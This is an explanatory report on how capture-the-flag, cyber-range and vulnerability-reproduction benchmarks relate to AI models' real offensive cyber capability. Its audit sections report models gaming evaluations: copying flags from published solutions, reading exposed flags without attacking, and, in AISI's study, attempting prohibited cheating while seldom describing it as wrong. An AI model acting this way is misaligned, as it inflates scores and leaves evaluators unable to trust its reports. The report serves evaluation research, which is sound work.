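# Capture-the-flag and cyber-range scores compared with AI performance against real software targets

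## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one score to predict another?

Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges are the two tests that AI developers and governments rely on most to judge how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking puzzle with a known solution, in which the attacker must recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in the target. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, in which the attacker must work through a series of steps to reach a goal such as stealing a database. Both are safe, cheap to repeat and easy to grade by machine, but the worry is about attacks on real targets, meaning software and networks that people built for actual use. A CTF or range score therefore matters only as a proxy for how a model would perform against real targets, which is too expensive or dangerous to measure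 directly.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers tend to report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself, although users and policymakers look to a mathematics benchmark to learn whether the system can do mathematics. Psychologists, who have the same trouble with questionnaires, use the term construct validity for the match between a measurement and the thing it should measure. Construct validity is a particular problem for hacking tests because making a test safe and repeatable usually means removing some of what makes attacks hard.

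### Some vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner has not authorised. (The US standards agency NIST lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit.) Flaws that become public normally get an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, and people in the field call one of these known flaws "a CVE". An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as running the attacker's code on the target. A proof of concept shows only that the flaw is real, often just by crashing the program.

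A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when somebody finds it, but the term is used loosely. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, while *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from the US vulnerability-coordination centre CERT/CC, lists three common definitions of "zero day exploit". Some benchmarks use the term even more loosely. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the "zero-day" setting in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws from the public CVE catalogue, means only that the AI receives no description of the flaw. Those flaws already have CVE numbers, and a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

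An oracle is any automatic signal that an attempt has worked, such as a correct flag. For C and C++ programs, another is a crash forced by a sanitizer, a set of checks that developers compile into a program to catch illegal uses of memory. Oracles can mislead, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) treat the flag as "necessary but not sufficient" in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of exploit writing, so a second AI system also reads the record of each attempt to check that the solver used the intended vulnerability and not an easier one nearby.

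The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an AI agent is testing the harness and model together. A statement like "the model scores 40%" therefore always describes the model's performance with a particular harness.

It has a number of attempts hidden in it too. Testers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Take the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in which 50 of 200 runs succeed. The chance that a single run works, pass@1, is 50/200, or 0.25. Ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 0.06, so pass@10 is about 0.94. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that this shortcut comes out slightly low when the 0.25 is itself an estimate. The better method counts,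 among all the ways of drawing k runs from the n on record, the share that contain at least one of the c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the answer for ten runs is 0.95.

So the same model can look like a poor attacker or an almost certain one on the same challenge, depending on k. The right k depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of an open-source library can retry many times, while an intruder on a monitored network may get one try before somebody notices. The arithmetic above also applies only to a single challenge. If a model always solves half of a test's challenges and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.5.

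### From puzzle to live network

CTF puzzles are at the artificial end of the range. Cybench, a widely used set, draws 40 tasks from four competitions, and *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the first human team to solve each one took between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Even the hard ones contain a flaw that somebody wrote on purpose, usually in a small program, and the solver knows that a solution exists.

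Some tests use full-size, real codebases by rebuilding known vulnerabilities in containers, which are sealed, reproducible copies of the software and its surroundings. *CyberGym* (2025) does this for 1,507 accidental flaws from 188 projects, with an average codebase of roughly 390,000 lines. The fixes for these flaws are public, and often full write-ups are too. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, warns that success on such tasks can therefore mix reasoning with recall.

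Test organisers can prevent solvers from relying on recall by planting a new vulnerability in a real project. No advisory describes the flaw, so the solver has to find it, and the organisers can grade the attempt because they know the answer. But they also choose where to put the flaw, and one invented for a test may not resemble those that programmers introduce by mistake.

Simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a long sequence of steps. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM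 Evaluation* (2026) lists reconnaissance, stolen credentials, movement from machine to machine, reverse engineering and finally the removal of data from a protected database. Ghanem (2025) explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built ranges because the public CTFs it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's published range results still come from easy targets, which it describes as small, undefended networks with the attacker already inside.

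Current production software comes with no such guarantee. Nobody knows whether there is a flaw to find, or whether finding it would be useful. Irregular lists reasons a real flaw may be useless: the vulnerable code may not run in the configuration that people deploy, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the bug may not combine with others into anything that matters. FrontierCyber tries to keep this uncertainty in a repeatable test. It gives models a fixed objective on current phones, databases and other systems, with no planted flaw, and uses a hidden flag only to confirm the outcome.

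A live network also has people on it, and an attacker's actions there have consequences. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists the main differences from CTFs as having to tell vulnerable machines from secure ones, carry an attack from one machine to another, and get past working defences. AISI's ranges do not penalise a model for actions likely to trigger alerts, though on a live network such actions may end the attack.

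This order is rough because realistic software and realistic surroundings are different things, and most tests sacrifice one for the other. A range is laid out much more like a live network than a production library is, but the software inside it may be much easier to break than that library.

### Four kinds of work

Tests also differ in the tasks they set. Discovery means finding a vulnerability. Reproduction means producing an input that triggers one, typically from a description. Exploitation means turning that trigger into something an attacker wants, and multi-step operation means combining several such gains to reach a goal. CyberGym in its main mode measures reproduction. ExploitGym measures exploitation by giving the solver an input that already triggers the flaw and requiring the solver to extend it until it runs unauthorised code. A CTF often combines discovery and exploitation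 into one pass-or-fail result, so a model can score zero because it never found the flaw or because it found the flaw but could not exploit it.

A model that is good at reproducing vulnerabilities, which means writing inputs that trigger them, can still be poor at exploiting them. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write the triggering inputs that were missing for some of the real-world vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, because it had done well at reproduction in CyberGym. The same model then turned only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities into working exploits within the two-hour limit, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 120.

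This complicates every comparison between a test and the real world. If a model does well on CTFs but finds few vulnerabilities in production software, the gap may be due to the realism of the target, or to differences in the tasks themselves.

### What "predicts" can mean

People who say that a test predicts real performance could mean any of four things. They could mean that the model that does better on the test also does better against real targets. They could mean that the success rates match, so that a model that succeeds 60% of the time on the test also succeeds 60% of the time against real targets. A regulator is more likely to care whether the test shows a model crossing a danger threshold when it really does. Somebody tracking progress wants a big improvement on the test to go with a big improvement against real targets.

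Ranking is the least demanding of these and has the best record elsewhere in machine learning. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in image recognition the order of models carried over remarkably well from one dataset to another, while their accuracies did not carry over even between similar datasets. The essay gives less reason to expect stable rankings among language models. Each has trained on a different and unknown amount of material resembling the test, so a weaker model may score higher because it saw more of that material. Matching rates requires a denominator, which production software lacks because nobody has a full list of the flaws a model could have found.

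A comparison of two models shows how the four meanings differ. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three suites: Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks; CyScenarioBench, which consists of multi-stage attack scenarios; and FrontierCyber, which uses real systems.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
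| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

(The rows do not all count in the same way. The first four give average success rates and the last gives challenges solved. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's 59% average goes with at least one success on nine of the ten scenarios.)

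Astra leads in every row, if only by a point in evasion, so the short tasks rank the models correctly. But they greatly overstate the success rate on real systems, where Astra scores 38% despite a perfect score in vulnerability research and exploitation. They also understate the improvement from Sol to Astra. Astra's score is about 1.2 times Sol's on that short suite and 2.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber. Part of the reason is that a model at 85% or 94% has little room left to improve. A test is called saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. The improvement also varies within FrontierCyber, where success rose from 14% to 63% on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones.

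The danger threshold can be compared with an outside judgement, OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework reserves the level "Critical" for models that can, for example, develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI (2026) rated Astra Critical, the first model to be placed at that level, and had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". If an official had set the threshold at 80% on the short vulnerability tasks, Sol would have crossed it despite not being rated Critical. A threshold of 95% would have flagged Astra but not Sol, but nobody could have known from the short tasks alone to choose that number. OpenAI's own threshold is also unclear. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict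 with OpenAI's wording, although the two companies may well mean different things by "hardened".

Comparing two models from one developer can show that the four meanings are distinct, but not that CTFs rank models reliably, since a coin toss would put two models in the right order half the time. Small numbers of runs can also make a reliable CTF ranking look wrong. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of AISI's CTF tasks but completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, so the apparent reversal in ranking rests on a single run.

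### Two errors

This matters most for inability arguments, in which a developer claims that a model cannot cause a given harm because it fails tests of the skills the harm requires. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the argument as a claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) requires that, for a proxy test to support that claim, failing it must imply that the risk in question is of no concern. Any model above the danger threshold on real targets must therefore pass the test, though a model that passes need not be dangerous. A test can rank models correctly and still not meet this requirement. Success rates on the test don't need to match those on real targets, and a test much easier than a real attack could be enough, as long as every dangerous model passes.

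A test gives a false alarm when a model without the real ability scores high, and false reassurance when a model with the ability scores low. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a possible false alarm in results from Booz Allen, a US contractor. It reports that every model scored near the ceiling on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine unseen flaw in a large production library. One flaw in one library is thin evidence about how often this happens. Quizzes are a clearer case. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), found that models scored about 70% on questions of security knowledge but 20 to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend at once.

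False alarms waste money and cause delay, but false reassurance can put a capable attack tool into general release. It is also harder to notice, because a score of zero has many possible causes. The testers may not have drawn out what the model could do, or the test may be faulty. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. When Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not show that the earlier version could have done so, but anyone still relying on the failing score by then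 would have been wrong about the newer version, which had the same name.

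## What does a solved capture-the-flag challenge show?

The grader of a CTF challenge checks only whether the solver has produced the right secret string, called the flag. A model usually gets the flag by breaking into the target as the challenge's author intended, but it may also find it in a badly hidden file or online, or reproduce it from its training data. All of these count as solves, so how well a CTF score measures hacking skill depends on how common each one is.

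### How a suite is built and scored

Suites for testing AI mostly reuse challenges from human competitions. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, which contains 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) has 200 from New York University's annual student contest. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wanted harder tasks, so they took the 40 in *Cybench* (2024) from professional-level competitions. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and a miscellaneous category.

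Each Cybench task has a description, a set of starter files and an evaluator. The AI types commands into a Linux machine with security tools installed, and any server it has to attack runs in a separate container. In the example that Zhang and colleagues work through, the AI gets a full copy of the server's code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag is only on the running server, so the AI has to find the flaw in the code and then exploit it on the server. The evaluator gives a score of 1 if the AI submits the right flag, or if the flag shows up in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

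Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task, which automatically confirms that the task still works. They measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve the task, because the points organisers assign before a contest are guesses.

Scoring each task 1 or 0 hides partial progress, so Cybench can also break a task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, more than any other model in the study, but solved only 10% of the tasks without them. *Reveree* (2026), which scores reverse engineering attempts in eight stages, found a similar mismatch. Of nine models, OpenAI's Codex got furthest through the stages on average but captured the fewest flags. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary tests that no model took full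 control of any of ten target machines. A plain flag count would have given every model zero, but the best of the ten models tested later reached 35% of the intermediate checkpoints.

### From 17.5% to 100%

In the original 2024 Cybench study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on single attempts, solving seven tasks (17.5%). It reached 20% with three attempts per task and either web search or a more interactive terminal. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

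Scores were much higher a year later. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that, with ten attempts at each challenge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single attempts and solved every challenge within 30 attempts, and declared the test saturated. Mythos Preview then succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran in April. While preparing those results, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong. With that fixed, Opus 4.6 also scores 100% on single attempts.

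The rise in these figures is far too large to be explained by differences in testing, though those differences mean the figures are not directly comparable. Testers left out different challenges that they could not get to run, allowed different numbers of attempts and set different spending caps. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative" about its best models, and it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results. It now puts more weight on tests involving known flaws in real projects and on work with real-world code.

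GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF in 2023, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in early 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported solving 81 of 85 with ordinary prompting, common tools and up to five attempts per task. Weak testing therefore explained part of the earlier models' low scores.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that by late 2025 the security company Armadin considered public cybersecurity benchmarks "useless", because its own agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has a reason to criticize the free alternatives, but Anthropic's perfect scores are further evidence for its view.

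### How the models got their flags

A perfect score does not rule out shortcuts. For *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and two other suites. They looked for shortcuts in 1,435 attempts using CTF-ABACUS, a system they built to audit each attempt from its trace, the full record of commands and their output.

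CTF-ABACUS first converts the trace into a single time-ordered list of steps. An AI judge labels each step with a technique and a phase of a professional penetration test (an authorised break-in). The phases run from gathering information through analysing vulnerabilities to exploiting them and acting on the result. The system then locates three events: the first real use of a flaw against the target, the first appearance of the flag, and its submission. It can read the last two directly from the trace, but identifying the first requires judgement, and the researchers had no reference solutions to compare with.

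CTF-ABACUS calls a solve genuine if the flag came from the target after a real attack, and an "undemonstrated exploit" if it came from the target with no attack before it. Flags from outside sources count as looked up. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and people decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

The 1,056 flags that the models recovered break down as follows:

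| How the flag turned up | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After an executed attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Readable on the target without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of solves backed by an executed attack varied by suite, from 62% on Cybench to 87%. Most of the suspicious flags had been left where the model could read them, through a fault in the challenge or in how the testers set it up, and had little to do with memorization.

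One of these cases is the Cybench task Robust CBC. The first human team to solve it took almost 25 hours, longer than for any other task in the suite, and in 2024 no model could solve it even with hints. In the audit, the flag was directly exposed, and all six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that all six could now do the hardest cryptography in the suite.

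Milner and colleagues then rescored every model, counting only flags backed by an executed attack. They report that each model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%, though these look like percentage points. Across the study, the models recovered a flag in 76% of usable attempts and backed it with an executed attack in about 55%, a fall of 21 points, or 27% of the original score. This standard is strict, because some cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges can be solved by reasoning carefully about the files provided, which also takes real skill. Including the 115 flags that models worked out in their reasoning reduces the average fall to about 12 points.

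The order of the models also changed. The rank correlation between the original and verified scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It ranged from −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges to 0.88 on Cybench. The order most likely changed because the models' original scores were close together. There were only six models, and all of them lost a similar amount. The choice of model explained almost none of the variation between runs, and considerably less than the choice of suite. The audit is therefore weak evidence that some models are much more prone to shortcuts than others.

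Another weakness of the audit is that it relies on AI models for its central judgement, whether a real attack took place, and one of the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8, was also among the models under test. The judges came from different companies and gave similar results, which eases this concern. Security researchers rechecked 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine, but with only 86.7% of the verdicts that it was undemonstrated. On very easy challenges, even people have trouble telling an exploit from a shortcut.

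The set-up may also have produced some of the shortcuts. The models recovered a median of only 36% of the flags in Cybench, which Anthropic had declared saturated months earlier. A cap of $3 per attempt probably explains part of the low score. But in both of the runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail, the model could not reach something it needed. In the Cybench run, the target server never responded, and Claude Opus 4.8 eventually found the flag in a published solution. In the InterCode-CTF run, a file would not download, and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the flag from its reasoning after calling the challenge well known. When a challenge can't be solved as intended, a model can only get the flag some other way, so broken challenges raise the share of shortcuts. Old suites are known to have this problem. Turtayev and colleagues had left out twelve InterCode-CTF tasks because they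 depended on online resources that were no longer available.

Milner and colleagues tried to detect unsupported solves without reading whole traces, using a simple detector that looked at the command that produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported solves as suspect, but also 28.2% of the solves with an executed attack. The detector couldn't distinguish the two groups because the same command can be part of careful analysis in one run and a lucky find in another.

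### Challenges the model has seen before

Only 17 flags in the audit came from memory or a search, but that count would not include flags a model captured by remembering how to solve a challenge and then carrying out the attack, because the trace would look genuine. To detect that kind of help, researchers have to compare results on old and new challenges.

For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five competitions while they were still running, before anyone had published solutions. All the agents played through one team account. Software kept their progress separate and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affected the human contest. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two harnesses. The average success rate was 14.4% on the reused challenges of NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% on the live ones.

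The live challenges may have been harder, which could also explain the gap. Lee and colleagues found that the difficulty weights the website CTFtime gives to the competitions were broadly comparable, but they accept that these weights are a crude measure and that they cannot separate the two explanations. The models are also old, and the gap may be different for current ones.

Averaged over both harnesses, the three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, which is mildly reassuring about rankings. But the order did not hold within each harness. In D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 was clearly ahead on the old challenges but slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Flash on the live ones, where it tied with Claude. With scores of around 5%, there are very few solves to base a ranking on.

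A second experiment tests the cause more directly. Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use anything they already knew about a challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. Their success rate on the old suite dropped from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 solves to 35. Memory of the challenges probably explains some of that drop. But a model may not be able to ignore what it has memorized, and the instruction may also discourage it from using ordinary knowledge that would be fair in any contest.

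Access to the web had a bigger effect. Human players search all the time, so Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool, and its success rate on the old suite rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Across three models and 180 challenges, that is 62 extra solves. The logs contained 71 cases in which an agent looked up existing solutions, and in 63 of them it copied the flag. Copying could therefore account for the entire improvement. Web access makes a hacking test more realistic in one way, but it also lets agents look up the answers to old public challenges.

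Other evidence suggests that the problem is uneven. *Reveree* asked models for flags after showing them only a challenge's description, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%), while no model gave an exact flag for any challenge in NYU CTF Bench. Models also failed some challenges they had previously solved when the challenges were renamed or their descriptions reworded, with GPT-5 losing up to 30% of its solves on the NYU challenges. Part of this drop was probably luck, because the researchers reran only challenges that a model had already solved, once each, so its score could fall but not rise.

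*Reveree* also found that easy challenges may not test the skill they are meant to test. Only 6% of successful runs on the picoCTF reverse-engineering tasks involved taking the program apart to see its structure, compared with 36% of unsuccessful runs. Many of these tasks come with source code, so there may be little to reverse-engineer. On the harder NYU challenges, recognising the program's main algorithm was more common in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones.

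### Prohibited shortcuts

Reading an exposed flag may not break any rule. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined more worrying shortcuts, those that a task's rules prohibit or that fall outside its scope. Every model AISI examined attempted them at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

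These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI does not say that its scores are inflated by that much. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the published figures. An AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models did little to help detect cheating, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, although it expects their attempts to become harder to detect.

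One of the starkest cases of cheating occurred on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, similar to the broken challenges in the CTF-ABACUS study. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anyone who publishes a raw flag count without reading the traces is therefore assuming a lot about how the model behaved.

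### What a verified solve establishes

If the challenge is new and someone has read the trace and confirmed that the attack is real, a single solve shows that the model, in that harness, can carry out at least one technique from start to finish without human help. Repeated success adds evidence of reliability, so Mythos Preview's 350 successes in 350 attempts would be impressive even on a saturated test, provided that the solves were clean.

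How much this carries over depends on how closely the challenge resembles real work. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTFs can be good proxies for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve flaws from the CVE catalogue. They base this argument on what the tasks contain and did not test any model against real targets. They also say that a typical CTF demonstrates one skill in a self-contained setting. In the CTF-ABACUS traces, less than 2% of the steps came after the exploit, and most of those only read the flag. An intruder in a company's network would still have to find the valuable data and get it out. Even in a clean solve, the model also knew beforehand that the challenge had a solution.

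The case for using CTFs anyway is mostly practical. *AgentLSD* (2026) accepts that flags are artificial and challenges are puzzles, but notes that the correct flag gives an objective measure of success, while the result of open-ended security work may depend on the assessor's judgement. Researchers can give the same challenge to many models, or change one detail while keeping the flaw and the flag fixed to see what difference it makes. The work is also safe because the AI attacks a disposable container. *InterCode* notes that some of the required commands could irreversibly damage a real system. CTFs are also cheap to run. In *Reveree*, the nine models cost between $0.86 and $2.87 per solved challenge, so a tester can afford hundreds of runs, which is hardly possible when an expert must confirm each result.

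Challenges and graders need maintenance even when grading is objective. All the challenges in NYU CTF Bench were checked by hand to confirm they could be solved, yet Lee and colleagues later found 26 that had to be repaired or removed. Anthropic's grader only had to recognise a correct flag, but for a time it marked right answers wrong.

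## What do benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities measure?

Test designers can get closer to real work than a CTF does by reusing the thousands of accidental flaws that maintainers have already fixed in large, widely used projects. OpenAI now relies heavily on such tests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it retired its CTF suite because the suite was saturated, and adopted benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use past flaws in a browser engine and other real software. It also retired CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities too, so using real flaws doesn't guarantee that a test stays hard.

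### How a past vulnerability becomes a test

CyberGym takes its vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has found more than 13,000 of them in open-source projects since 2016. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. When an input causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz saves it, reports the problem to the developers and keeps checking until the crash no longer happens, so its records show the day the developers fixed the flaw. *CyberGym* describes searching that day's code changes for the patch, which is the first change after which the saved input no longer causes a crash. The test designers then have the code from just before and just after the fix, and an input that triggers the flaw.

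The benchmark's designers compile the vulnerable and patched versions of the software with sanitizers and put them in containers. GPT-4.1 rewrites the developers' note on the patch as a short description of the flaw. The designers drop a case if the note is too vague, if the saved input no longer works, or if it duplicates another case. This leaves 1,507 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and April 2025.

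In the main version of the test, the AI receives the description and the unfixed code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Other versions give it more information or less. It can try inputs on the unfixed program as often as it likes. The grader then runs an input on both programs, and the attempt succeeds if the unfixed one crashes and the fixed one doesn't. The second run is meant to exclude inputs that crash the program for some other reason. No person or AI judge has to look at the result, which keeps a test of this size affordable.

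The task is hard for people and for older tools. *CyberGym* cites estimates that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal one in an OSS-Fuzz project. The method limits the test to flaws that sanitizers can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Such errors account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, but the test leaves out flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing password check.

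### From 20% to saturation

When CyberGym came out in 2025, the best systems were GPT-5, which solved 22.0% of the tasks with extended reasoning but only 7.7% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 17.9%. They mostly solved tasks that needed short inputs and few steps. Models trained for software engineering scored 2% or less, so skill at fixing ordinary bugs barely carried over to these tasks.

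Less than a year later, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym. depthfirst, a security company with its own internal benchmark, reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. It argues that the industry should stop using the main version of the test as its primary measure. It says flaws in the test cause some of the remaining failures, so the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than useful skill.

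*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and so treats 95% as the highest achievable score. Epoch AI suspects that the real ceiling is lower and that the test is essentially saturated, partly because Anthropic found that frontier models cause a crash in more than 95% of the tasks when a crash from any flaw counts. Much of the gap between a top model's score and a perfect score may therefore come from crashes that the intended flaw didn't cause.

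### Crashes from the wrong flaw

The grader checks only whether each version of the program crashes. If the fixed version contains repairs to two flaws, an input that triggers either one will pass. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a case from HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The intended flaw was in how the library handled one kind of font table, but the input from Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 contained no such table. The input crashed a different part of the library and passed because the fixed version also included an unrelated repair there.

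The grader can also reject a correct input if it crashes both the unpatched and patched versions. This may happen because developers sometimes fix a flaw in one place but miss nearly identical code elsewhere.

Ding and Wu looked for such problems in all 1,507 tasks. An AI model assessed each task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two assessments disagreed. Reviewers then checked 90 of the other 1,400 without seeing the labels, and overturned two. The audit found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. For a separate part of the study, Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 once on every task and examined which flaw each successful input had triggered:

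| Problem with the task | Tasks | GLM-5.3's pass rate | Passes from another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 3.7% |
| Fixed version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 12.9% |
| Description and patch both concern a different flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 0% |

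The 22.4% is much higher than Epoch AI's 5%, but Epoch AI estimated only the share of tasks that make a perfect score impossible. Ding and Wu counted every task with an inconsistency, and GLM-5.3 still passed 234 of those 338 tasks.

GLM-5.3's overall score was 85.3%. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of its 1,286 passes came from the wrong flaw, and they had too little evidence to classify another 10. Without these 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%. But the grader also rejected 20 inputs that triggered the right flaw in the unfixed version, because they crashed the fixed version too. Counting those as successes raises the score to 80.1%, so the net inflation is about five points.

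These corrections are uncertain. Most of the verdicts on which flaw caused a crash came from a simple comparison of crash reports, nearly all the rest came from an AI model, and nobody has independently checked them. The corrections also come from a single run of one model. Still, an error of around five points makes a lead of two or three points at the top of the leaderboard meaningless.

Whether the crash came from the described flaw matters less for judging how dangerous a model is, because an attacker wouldn't care. GLM-5.3's HarfBuzz input exposed a real defect, and in the original CyberGym experiments, agents trying to reproduce old flaws sometimes found new ones by accident. The audit undermines the narrower claim that a pass means the model understood the flaw in the description and reproduced it.

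SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of two browsers, has the same problem as CyberGym. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, so the company added an AI agent that reads the solver's record and checks whether repairing the intended files makes the input harmless.

### Why a crash is not an attack

Even the right crash shows only that the program misused its memory. An attacker usually wants the program to keep running and carry out the attacker's instructions. A sanitizer prevents this by stopping the program at the first memory error, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild CyberGym's programs without sanitizers before using them in ExploitGym.

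*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks the route from a flaw to a full attack into 16 steps, called flags, in five stages. Its targets are 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. V8 is a hard target because its developers expect attackers to find flaws in it. It runs inside its own sandbox, a barrier meant to limit the damage if someone corrupts its memory. The AI gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch and debugging tools, but no input that triggers the flaw. The usual defences stay on.

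The table covers three of the nine models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage. Each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns per flaw, and a stage counts as reached if the model earned any of that stage's flags in any attempt. The last stage has two flags, which the table shows separately.

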